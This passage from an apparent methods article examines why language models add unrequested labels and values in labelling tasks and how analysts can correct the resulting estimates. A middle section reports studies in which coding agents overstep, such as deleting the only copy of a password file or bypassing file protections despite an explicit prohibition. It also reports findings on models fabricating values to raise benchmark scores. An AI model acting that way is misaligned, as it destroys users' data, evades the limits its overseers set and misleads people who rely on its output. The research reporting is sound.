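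Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". In the 2026 version of the argument, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a way to reduce errors on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. They therefore propose stating the penalty for errors in the prompt, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses. *I-CALM* (2026) applies this idea to models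 already in use by stating how answering and abstaining will be scored, without retraining.

#### Objections to the guessing argument

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of a model's guessing comes from benchmark scores. Measuring this would require training the same model under different scoring rules and comparing the results. Kalai and colleagues instead rely on the observation that developers choose data, methods and models partly by their scores.

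Models also differ more than a shared incentive would suggest. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The models still assigned a category 33.6% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B. Their developers presumably all cared about similar benchmarks, so even if the incentive is real, training can evidently overcome it.

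It is also hard to tell whether models fabricate citations because training rewards guessing or simply because they lack knowledge. Naboulsi tried to separate these causes by comparing questions about obscure but real publications with questions that had no correct citation. If rewards caused fabrication, Naboulsi expected it to rise most steeply with post-training for the obscure publications. Fabrication rose steeply for both kinds of question, with no significant extra rise for the obscure publications. However, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so the result neither supports the incentive explanation nor rules it out.

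*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data make some hallucination unavoidable, and that scoring only amplifies it.

The argument also applies only partly to forms. It assumes that a correct answer exists and that abstaining earns no points. In the kettle example, the correct entry for price is a blank. Some benchmarks, such as the one Zhang and colleagues built from business documents, use null as the correct value in such fields, so a blank earns points and a guess doesn't. A model could still have learned to guess from the way other tests are scored, but whether that habit carries over to forms is an open question.

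### A preference for adding

People asked to change something tend to add to it, even when removing something would work as well. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* describes an earlier experiment by Adams and colleagues in which participants had to stabilise a Lego structure that rested on a single corner block. They could add supporting blocks or remove the corner block. The later study's title indicates that the strength of the bias varies with age, culture and task.

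*Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-4 in one study and with GPT-4o in a second. One task was to make a pattern on a small grid symmetrical by filling or emptying squares, and the other was to edit a summary of a newspaper article. The researchers counted a solution as additive if it ended with more filled squares or more words. The table shows the share of additive solutions in the second study.

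| Task and condition | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, adding and removing equally quick | 69.1% | 95.6% |
| Grid, removing quicker | 40.3% | 96.3% |
| Summary, instruction to "change" it | 48.3% | 93.3% |
| Summary, instruction to "improve" it | 62.7% | 99.6% |

People switched to removing squares when that was quicker, but GPT-4o didn't. GPT-4o also made many mistakes, which could have distorted the comparison. But among correct grids alone, 95.2% of GPT-4o's solutions were additive, compared with 46.7% of people's.

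In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) asked models to make two Lego towers of four and five bricks the same height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 of its responses, while Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98.1% of its valid responses. The researchers repeated a single question 1,000 times, so these extreme figures don't measure how strongly each model prefers adding in general.

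The experiments show a bias in particular models and tasks, but they don't identify its cause. Uhler and colleagues point out that words such as "add" and "more" are more common in English than "subtract" and "less", and that GPT-3 predicted "adding" more often than "removing" after verbs of improvement. Addition bias could therefore be another pattern that models learn from text. In the summary task, a general tendency to write long answers would have the same effect.

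Labelling resembles these tasks only loosely. An editor can add to an existing object or cut from it, whereas a model labelling a review starts with an empty answer and has nothing to remove. The closest equivalent is asking a model to improve an existing list of codes, where it might add new codes and leave redundant ones alone. Addition bias is at most a suggestive explanation for what models add in a first round of labelling.

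### Unclear limits in the request

Sometimes a model adds something because the request doesn't say where to stop. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* distinguishes hallucinations caused by vague or misleading prompts from those caused by the model itself. The best experiments on unclear limits use coding agents, models that can run commands and change files on a computer.

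*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless tasks where they could do more than the user asked. In one task, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained two junk files and an old file with the only copy of some passwords. An agent that deleted the password file had completed the task but overstepped.

For 76 such scenarios, the researchers wrote two versions of the prompt that differed only in whether they included an explicit statement of what the agent could do. They tested the agent Claude Code with three underlying models:

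| Underlying model | Overstepped with the statement | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

This is experimental evidence that stating the limits matters, at least in these hand-picked scenarios. In a larger set that also varied the wording, files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The smaller figure is probably closer to the average effect over varied tasks.

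The agent software also affects how often models overstep. In the main benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which is more likely to ask before continuing. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with a different method, attributes 56% of the variation between combinations of software and model to the software and 21% to the model. But the highest rate in *SNARE*, 57.2%, was for OpenHands with another model, GLM-5, so neither study supports a fixed ranking of the software. The overall rate in *SNARE*, 19.5% of 10,000 runs, does not show how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the method favoured scenarios that had already made agents overstep.

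Even clear limits don't work with every model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found that an explicit prohibition on bypassing file protections stopped two of three recent models, but Kimi K3 continued to bypass them.

#### Why actions and labels may differ

An extra action can help an agent finish its task, as when it uses a password nobody told it to use, but an extra label doesn't help a model finish labelling. Agents also take many steps, and a run counts as a violation if even one step is unauthorised. If each of 20 steps had an independent 1% chance of being unauthorised, about 18% of runs would contain at least one unauthorised step.

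Most labelling prompts resemble the version with the explicit statement, because a closed list already specifies which labels the model can use. They often leave open whether the model may add a comment, or what it should do when no label fits. When the definition of a category is vague, the model may choose an interpretation without saying so, and the output then contains no visible addition.

### Matching causes to additions

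No single cause fits every kind of addition. The table gives the most plausible causes for each kind and an experiment that could test them.

| Addition | Plausible causes | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-list label | learned label names, no suitable label on the list | add a suitable label |
| Added dimension | companion dimensions in training text, unclear limits | change the subject of the texts |
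| Unrequested explanation | learned pattern, reward for fuller answers | compare training stages of one model |
| Fabricated value or quotation | habit of completing the form, reward for guessing | state a cost for errors |
| Unstated criterion | vague definition, familiar meaning of a label | clarify or swap the definition |
| Extra code during revision | addition bias | plant equal numbers of missing and redundant codes |

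Models may add unrequested explanations because they learned the pattern from examples or because training rewarded longer answers. These causes would take effect at different stages of training, which Naboulsi's model families could be used to compare directly. If models already often explain their labels after supervised fine-tuning, examples are enough to produce the explanations. A large further increase after preference training would point to length rewards, especially if the increase disappeared when developers repeated that training with a reward that ignores length. If models also add dimensions because of learned patterns, the dimensions should fit the subject, such as cleanliness for hotel reviews and atmosphere for restaurant reviews, whereas a length reward would favor any extra text.

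Researchers could separate guessing from the habit of completing forms by keeping the required fields unchanged and varying only the stated penalty for errors. A model that guesses to raise its score should invent fewer values as the penalty rises, provided the prompt also explains how to abstain. If the model mainly fills in fields out of habit, allowing "insufficient evidence" as a value in each field should reduce invention much more than raising the penalty does.

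Unclear limits are the easiest cause to test, because the test only requires adding a sentence to the prompt. If the shop adds "return nothing except these three scores" and the trustworthiness score disappears, the original wording was at least part of the problem. If the score remains, as Mistral-7B's explanations did under a similar instruction, the model's training is the more likely cause.

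## What additions do to an analysis and how to handle them

The damage an addition does depends largely on the software that reads the model's output. Suppose the online shop sorts customers' messages into billing, delivery and returns, and the model labels one of them "shipping-issue". A program that checks labels against the list may stop with an error, or it may skip the message and continue. Without that check, the program will add a fourth row to the table.

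The error is a nuisance, but somebody will look into it. A skipped message is worse because the table looks complete and only its total is too low. The fourth row is easy to see among three others, but an added row would be harder to see among the 112 topics in eBay's taxonomy. The hardest errors to notice are those that reach the table as permitted values, such as the invented 3 for the kettle's price or the "PROTEST" that a script extracted from "COUNTER PROTEST".

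### Outputs that never reach the table

*Parsing* means turning the model's text into fields that a program can use. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated witnesses, used a program that took everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace and read it as JSON, a common format for structured data. An unrequested explanation before or after the JSON therefore did not interfere with parsing unless it contained a brace. The program recorded each failure as an error and moved on to the next item without retrying. The study did not fill in missing values or separately check that every field was present.

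In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study of 14 LLM judges, such validation failures left about 18,000 of 193,000 outputs without a label. Smaller models tended to have more missing labels.

The missing rows are also rarely a random sample. *AMEL* (2026) examines how earlier messages in a conversation affect models' yes-or-no judgments. Of 84,088 responses, 5,965 (7.1%) contained no usable yes or no. The rate was 9.7% in the baseline condition and between 6.3% and 7.4% in the other three, so comparing conditions also means comparing slightly different sets of cases. Two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, produced 68% of the failures, often by starting with a phrase such as "This depends on". Those may well be the cases where a yes or no is hardest to justify, and dropping them would make the models look more decisive than they were.

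The researcher repeated the main analysis without Opus and got the same overall effect to two decimal places. This check is worth copying, although Qwen3 30B, which stayed in the analysis, had even more failures than Opus.

*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) proposes using a model as an annotator only if its rate of invalid answers is consistently low. In that study, models scored each document three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and a document counted as invalid only if all three answers were invalid. If a model gave invalid answers 20% of the time and the failures were independent, only 0.8% of documents would count as invalid. The rate of invalid answers can therefore be much higher than the rate of invalid documents.

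### Sixty messages with a label nobody defined

Suppose the model labels 600 of 1,000 messages as billing, 250 as delivery, 90 as returns and 60 as "shipping-issue". In truth, 40 of the 60 are about delivery and 20 are about returns, and all the other labels are right. The true share of delivery messages is therefore 29.0% (290 of 1,000). The table shows what the shop would report under four ways of handling the 60.

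| Handling of the 60 messages | Billing | Delivery | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 60.0% | 29.0% | 11.0% |
| Drop them | 63.8% | 26.6% | 9.6% |
| Keep "shipping-issue" as a separate category | 60.0% | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Map all of them to delivery | 60.0% | 31.0% | 9.0% |
| Replace each with a random label from the list (average result) | 62.0% | 27.0% | 11.0% |

Dropping the 60 leaves 940 messages with perfectly correct labels and still gives the wrong share. It even changes the share of billing, a category the invented label had nothing to do with. If d is the proportion of messages dropped, p the share of delivery among those that remain and q the share among those dropped, the error is

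p − true share = d(p − q)

Here the error is 0.06 × (0.266 − 0.667), or −2.4 percentage points. It is zero only if the dropped messages resemble the rest, and messages that prompted a model to invent a label probably differ.

Before reading any of the 60, the shop can work out that the true share is between 25.0%, if none of them are about delivery, and 31.0%, if all of them are. This assumes the other labels are right.

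An error of a few points can matter more in a comparison. For example, the shop might keep the separate category in March, and an updated model might label another 1,000 messages correctly in April using only the three listed labels. If the true shares are the same in both months, delivery problems will seem to rise from 25.0% to 29.0%. This rise would be statistically significant on a standard test, with a p-value of about 0.04, although only the set of labels the model uses has changed.

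### Correcting the estimate with a hand-labelled sample

The shop could read all 60 messages in less than an hour and, in this example, get exactly the right answer. But that works only because the other 940 labels are correct. The shop doesn't know this, so it also needs people to check messages with ordinary-looking labels.

Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, recommend a method called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model labels all N texts, people label a random sample of n, and the analyst uses the sample to estimate the model's average error. With f for the model's label and Y for the human one, each equal to 1 for delivery and 0 otherwise, the estimated share is

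mean of f over all N texts + mean of (Y − f) over the n hand-labelled texts

Suppose the shop has mapped all 60 messages to delivery, so the model's share is 31%. In a random sample of 100 messages, people find 28 about delivery, compared with 30 under the mapped labels. The mean human-minus-model difference is −2 points, so the corrected estimate is 29%.

That it exactly equals the true share is luck. Among the 1,000 messages, 20 have wrongly become delivery, so a sample of 100 will contain two of them on average. About one sample in eight will contain none, and then the estimate will stay at 31%. A sample with four would lower it to 27%. The formula for a 95% confidence interval takes account of this:

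estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ²(f)/N + σ²(f − Y)/n)

The first term is the variance of the model's labels, and the second is the variance of its errors. If the model and the people disagree on just those two messages, the margin is about 4 points, so the interval runs from 25% to 33%. This margin treats the 1,000 messages as a sample of all the messages the shop receives. If the estimate covers just these 1,000, the first term disappears and the margin is about 2.7 points, although the formula is only a rough guide with so few disagreements.

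Without the model, the 100 hand-labelled messages would give 28% with a margin of nearly 9 points. The model's labels make the estimate considerably more precise, but only because they are mostly right. With a very large N, the correction gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone if the variance of f − Y is smaller than the variance of Y. For a category with a true share of 29%, the correction therefore helps only if the model and the people disagree on less than about one message in five. For a category with a share of 2%, the limit is roughly one in fifty, so the correction will often be of little use for rare categories.

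The sample has to come from all 1,000 messages. If a script has already dropped the 60, people will check only the remaining 940, find no errors, and appear to confirm the wrong figure of 26.6%. The shop could check a larger proportion of the odd labels than of the ordinary ones, but the analysis then has to weight each message according to its known chance of selection.

### How often model labels lead to false conclusions

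Many analyses test whether two groups differ, which requires more than an accurate share. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labels change the result of such a test. They use "LLM hacking" for any false conclusion, intended or not, that follows from the researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings.

They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis they fitted the same logistic regression twice, once with the human labels and once with the model's:

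logit P(y = 1) = α + βx

Here y is the label and x is the group. A conclusion counted as false if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The table gives the rates for five of the models and for labels chosen at random.

| Source of labels | False difference found | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall risk |
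|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 34.5% | 5.0% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o it is 31%, the average of 26.3% for hypotheses without a real difference and 36.0% for those with one. The share of published findings based on GPT-4o's labels that are false may differ from 31%, because it depends on which hypotheses researchers choose to test.

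Removing out-of-list labels would have done almost nothing to lower these rates. Baumann and colleagues had already excluded every combination of model, task and prompt in which more than 1% of outputs matched no valid category, so nearly all of the false conclusions came from labels on the list. In one task, even some combinations with an F1 of 93% led to a false conclusion half the time. This can happen when a model's few errors are concentrated in one of the groups.

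#### How alarming the rates are

Part of the risk comes from how the study defines a false conclusion. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's give 0.051, the two analyses nearly agree, but the study counts this as a missed difference. Risk was highest near the 0.05 threshold, approaching 70% for some types of error. The researchers also tested whether the two estimated effects differed. The effects differed in 58% to 66% of the false conclusions, depending on the model, so at least a third of the false conclusions may have been due to chance differences close to the threshold.

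The models in the study are also old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and today's models should make fewer labelling errors. Larger models had a lower risk, but the gains shrank as size increased. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by almost 14 points, while going from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by 5. Nobody can infer a 2026 model's rate from these figures, but they are a good reason to measure it.

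The results on deliberate manipulation are more worrying. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Some success is unsurprising, since 18 models and at least five prompts per task give a dishonest researcher at least 90 attempts. But even with only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. A reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

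#### Whether to use the model's labels at all

Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies that use human labels. When they replaced some of the model's labels with human ones without a statistical correction, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference still appeared significant. Using 100 human labels and no model reduced this rate to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, a correction method, reduced it to the intended 5%, but correction also made the analysis miss more real differences, in some cases by as much as 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used model labels.

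This seems to contradict Halterman and Keith's advice to combine the two. One reason is that many of the datasets were small. The researchers allowed the human sample to be up to 70% of a dataset, and they treated the conclusion from that dataset's human labels as true. A sample containing most of the texts will tend to agree with the whole. A company with a million messages can't label 70% of them, and a test on the full million could detect differences far too small to show up in 1,000.

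How much the correction helps also depends on the model's accuracy. In the shop's example, the model was wrong about 2% of the messages, and the correction more than halved the margin of error. Many of the 37 tasks were much harder. A sensible approach is to calculate the estimate with the human labels alone and with the correction, then compare the widths of the intervals.

### When the definition is incomplete

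All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Halterman and Keith argue that this assumption fails when the codebook leaves out something that matters to the research question. They distinguish a scoring error, where someone misapplies a complete definition, from a conceptualization error, where the definition is incomplete. With a conceptualization error, even an annotator who follows the definition perfectly gives the wrong answer to the researcher's question.

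Suppose the shop wants to know how often its courier is late, but its codebook defines delivery only as "problems with the parcel". A customer writes that a kettle arrived on time with a dent in it. The model and the person who checks it both label the message as delivery. The human-minus-model difference is zero, so the correction changes nothing and the shop counts an on-time delivery as late.

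Human coders used to make such gaps harder to miss by asking questions, such as whether a strike counts as a protest or how many people have to be present. A model given only the word "protest" returns a plausible label instead of a question, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure". The definition also has to settle whether violent events count. The one used by ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, excludes events where the protesters are violent, while the ACE program's definition of a demonstration includes riots.

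#### A simulation with peaceful and violent protests

Halterman and Keith tested their argument on 10,000 simulated events per run, so they knew the right answer. A peaceful protest raised an outcome, such as support for the opposition, by 1, and a violent event lowered it. Annotators labelled only peaceful protests as protests when they used the complete codebook, but labelled both kinds of event as protests when they used the incomplete one, which didn't mention violence.

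The simulated experts labelled 1,000 events without mistakes under the codebook they had. The simulated model labelled all 10,000, with an error rate between 0% and 20%. The researchers then applied design-based supervised learning, which corrects regressions on the same principle as prediction-powered inference, and repeated each simulation 250 times.

The corrected estimates centred on the true effect of 1 at every error rate when the codebook was complete, but they were biased at every error rate, including 0%, when it was incomplete. A more accurate model made the estimates more precise in both cases.

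The paper gives the effect of a violent event as −5. By its own settings, about 74% of the events labelled as protests under the incomplete codebook are peaceful and 26% are violent, so the estimate should be about

0.743 × 1 + 0.257 × (−5) ≈ −0.54

and protests would seem to reduce support. But the published chart shows estimates on a scale from about 0.6 to 1.2. That would fit an effect of −0.5, which gives 0.61. The printed number may therefore contain an error. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, since either value produces a bias that the correction can't remove.

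The simulation's result follows from how the researchers set it up, because a method that trusts the experts will reproduce their definition even if it is wrong. The simulation is still useful because it shows that the usual remedies, a stronger model and a statistical correction, don't fix the problem. It doesn't show how often real codebooks are incomplete or how large the resulting bias is.

Halterman and Keith suggest two ways to judge whether a codebook is complete enough. Experts in the field should agree that it covers every aspect that could affect the result, and two experts working separately, using only the codebook, should give nearly identical labels. They admit that neither test is conclusive.

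#### When the human labels are doubtful too

People get tired, change their standards as they go along, or misread the text. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models for such tasks, in which case the "human" check is partly another model. Hansen therefore proposes a test that needs no human labels:

1. A model labels the original text.
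2. A model writes many new texts from that label.
3. Software measures how similar the new texts are in meaning to the original.
4. If the similarity is unusually low compared with what one would expect from a correct label, the researcher rejects the label.

Two conditions must hold first. When the model labels a text it wrote from a given label, it must assign that same label, and texts it wrote from different labels must be clearly different. Hansen acknowledges that two opposite errors can cancel out but considers this unlikely. For example, a model might label positive texts as negative and also write positive texts when asked for negative ones.

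The test might catch the price score the model invented for the kettle, because reviews written to express a 3 for price would mention money. It would be less useful when a definition is incomplete. If the model takes "delivery" to include dented kettles, it will probably read and write messages that way, and the label will pass. "Shipping-issue" could also pass, since it describes a late parcel fairly well. The test only checks whether a label fits the text, so somebody still has to check whether the label is on the list.

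### Choosing what to do with an invented label

**Re-asking** is the simplest remedy. The program sends the message again with the list and a note that the first label was invalid. This works well for spelling or formatting errors. But if no label on the list fits, asking again mostly pushes the model to choose one anyway, so the second prompt should include an option such as "other". The program should also keep the first answer, because 60 messages first labeled "shipping-issue" may point to a gap in the list.

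**Nearest-label matching** avoids another call to the model. Cory and Küpper (2026), in *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, use it in software that looks for personal data, such as email addresses, in the traffic that apps and websites send. The software picks the valid label l′ whose meaning, represented by φ(l′), has the highest cosine similarity to that of the invalid label l:

correct(l) = argmax cos(φ(l), φ(l′)), over all l′ on the list

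It makes the replacement only if the similarity is above a fixed threshold. Otherwise it rejects the label and, depending on the component, either discards the entry or flags it for re-asking. Cory and Küpper intend the replacement for harmless variations, such as "Date of birth" with different capitalization. The mapping that Kasliwal and Singh use at eBay works similarly.

The method compares only the labels, not the messages, so it treats all 60 "shipping-issue" messages the same way, and no threshold can send 40 to delivery and 20 to returns. With a low threshold they probably all become delivery, which gives 31.0%, and with a high one the software rejects them all.

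**Evidence-guided remapping** can separate them because it uses the source text. In *LEC-KG*, the system for extracting facts about sustainable development, each fact comes with the passage that supports it. When a relation isn't on the permitted list, a second call gives the model the fact, the passage and a shorter list of permitted relations, and the model can answer that none is suitable. To keep the choice manageable, the shorter list includes only relations in the broad category that the model chose the first time, on average 11 of the 89. If that category was wrong, the right relation isn't among the options. The experiments don't test this step separately, so we don't know how often the new relations are correct.

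*LEC-KG* **discards** a fact when remapping fails. The researchers preferred losing a fact to keeping a wrong one, partly because the system trains on the facts it accepts. Discarding is reasonable for a database in which each entry has to be correct, but it is much less suitable for estimating shares, because the missing entries distort every category's share.

A benchmark can instead replace each invalid answer with a random valid label. *BRIDGE* (2025), which tests models on clinical texts, did this in its classification tasks and reported the rate of valid answers for each setting. Treating an invalid answer as a guess is a defensible way to score a model, but in the shop's data it would mislabel about 40 of the 60 messages, including about 20 as billing.

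#### A separate field for new categories

Most projects do better if the model suggests new categories separately from the label it assigns. One field accepts only the listed labels and "other", and a second, optional field holds a suggested category. The shop counts only the first field. If "shipping-issue" keeps appearing in the second, someone reads those messages and decides whether it is a synonym for "delivery", a mixture of two categories or a new kind of problem. If it is a new kind of problem, the shop defines the category and has the model label all 1,000 messages again, because some messages labelled "delivery" may belong in it.

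The second field has drawbacks. Because it is open, a model may put filler in it, as happened in the cold-spraying project. A model may also suggest many names for the same thing. LEC-KG first let a model name relations freely and got more than 200 expressions, including "locatedIn", "situatedAt" and "withinRegionOf" for the same relation. It then used a model to help group the expressions by meaning, checked the groups by hand and reduced them to 89 standard relations.

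#### Letting the model invent labels on purpose

Some developers of online search go further and don't show the model the list at all. Suppose the shop needs to match the search "quiet kettle for a small kitchen" to one of its 500 product categories. The program prompts a small, cheap model to make up a plausible category, and the model returns "Kitchen / Small Appliances / Electric Kettles". Software then finds the most similar real category, perhaps "Kitchen & Dining / Kettles / Electric". The prompt stays short however many categories there are, and it doesn't need to change when one is added.

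This works because the invented name only has to be close to the right one. It suits long lists of descriptive names, where a slightly wrong category does little harm. It works poorly for a codebook with technical definitions, because the model never reads them. The software will find a nearest category for every search, even one for something the shop doesn't sell, unless the developer sets a minimum similarity. Since the final label always comes from the list, a conformance rate of 100% doesn't measure how well the method works.

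### An order of checks

The cheapest checks should come first, but the definition has to be settled before any of them mean much.

1. **Test the codebook.** Two people label the same 50 or so texts separately, using only the written definitions. Where they disagree because the document is silent, revise it before running the model.
2. **Compare the output with the request.** Save the raw output, then count parsing failures, out-of-list labels, missing fields and extra fields. Break the counts down by group, period and model, because uneven rates can create false differences.
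3. **Set the extras aside.** Calculate averages only from the requested fields, since one added score can reverse a ranking. Keep unrequested scores and comments in a separate file for review.
4. **Check support in the source.** Search for every quotation in the text it supposedly comes from. For required fields, look at texts that lack the information and see whether the model uses the escape option.
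5. **Read the additions.** With 60 odd labels, read all of them. With 6,000, read a random sample.
6. **Label a random sample by hand.** Draw it from the full set, before discarding anything, and hide the model's answers from the people who label it. In *Reading Between The Lines*, annotators worked this way with the same definitions as the LLM judge, so that disagreements would reflect how they applied the definitions.
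7. **Repeat the analysis.** Recalculate the main result with the additions dropped, kept separate and mapped, and with at least one other model or prompt. If the conclusion changes, report that.

When a model's stated reasons will influence a decision, it also helps to have the model write down its evidence before giving a verdict and to prevent changes to that evidence afterward.

### What to record

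Baumann and colleagues want researchers to report every model, version, prompt and setting they tried, explain how they chose among them, and publish both the human and the model labels with the analysis code. They also recommend registering the hypotheses and the planned choices in advance, which makes it harder to pick the prompt that gives the desired result.

For additions, a methods section should also give the number of each kind, the rule for handling them and the result without that rule. It should say whether the software used constrained decoding, because a conformance rate of 100% is then guaranteed. For the shop, a few sentences would be enough:

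> The model labelled all 1,000 messages. It labelled 60 (6.0%) as "shipping-issue", which is not in the codebook, and the analysts mapped all 60 to delivery. Two people then labelled a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 messages, using the same codebook and without seeing the model's labels. They labelled 28 messages in the sample as delivery, compared with 30 under the mapped labels. The corrected share of delivery messages is 29% (95% confidence interval 25% to 33%). The uncorrected share is 31.0% with the mapping, 26.6% if the 60 messages are excluded, and 25.0% if "shipping-issue" is kept as a separate category.
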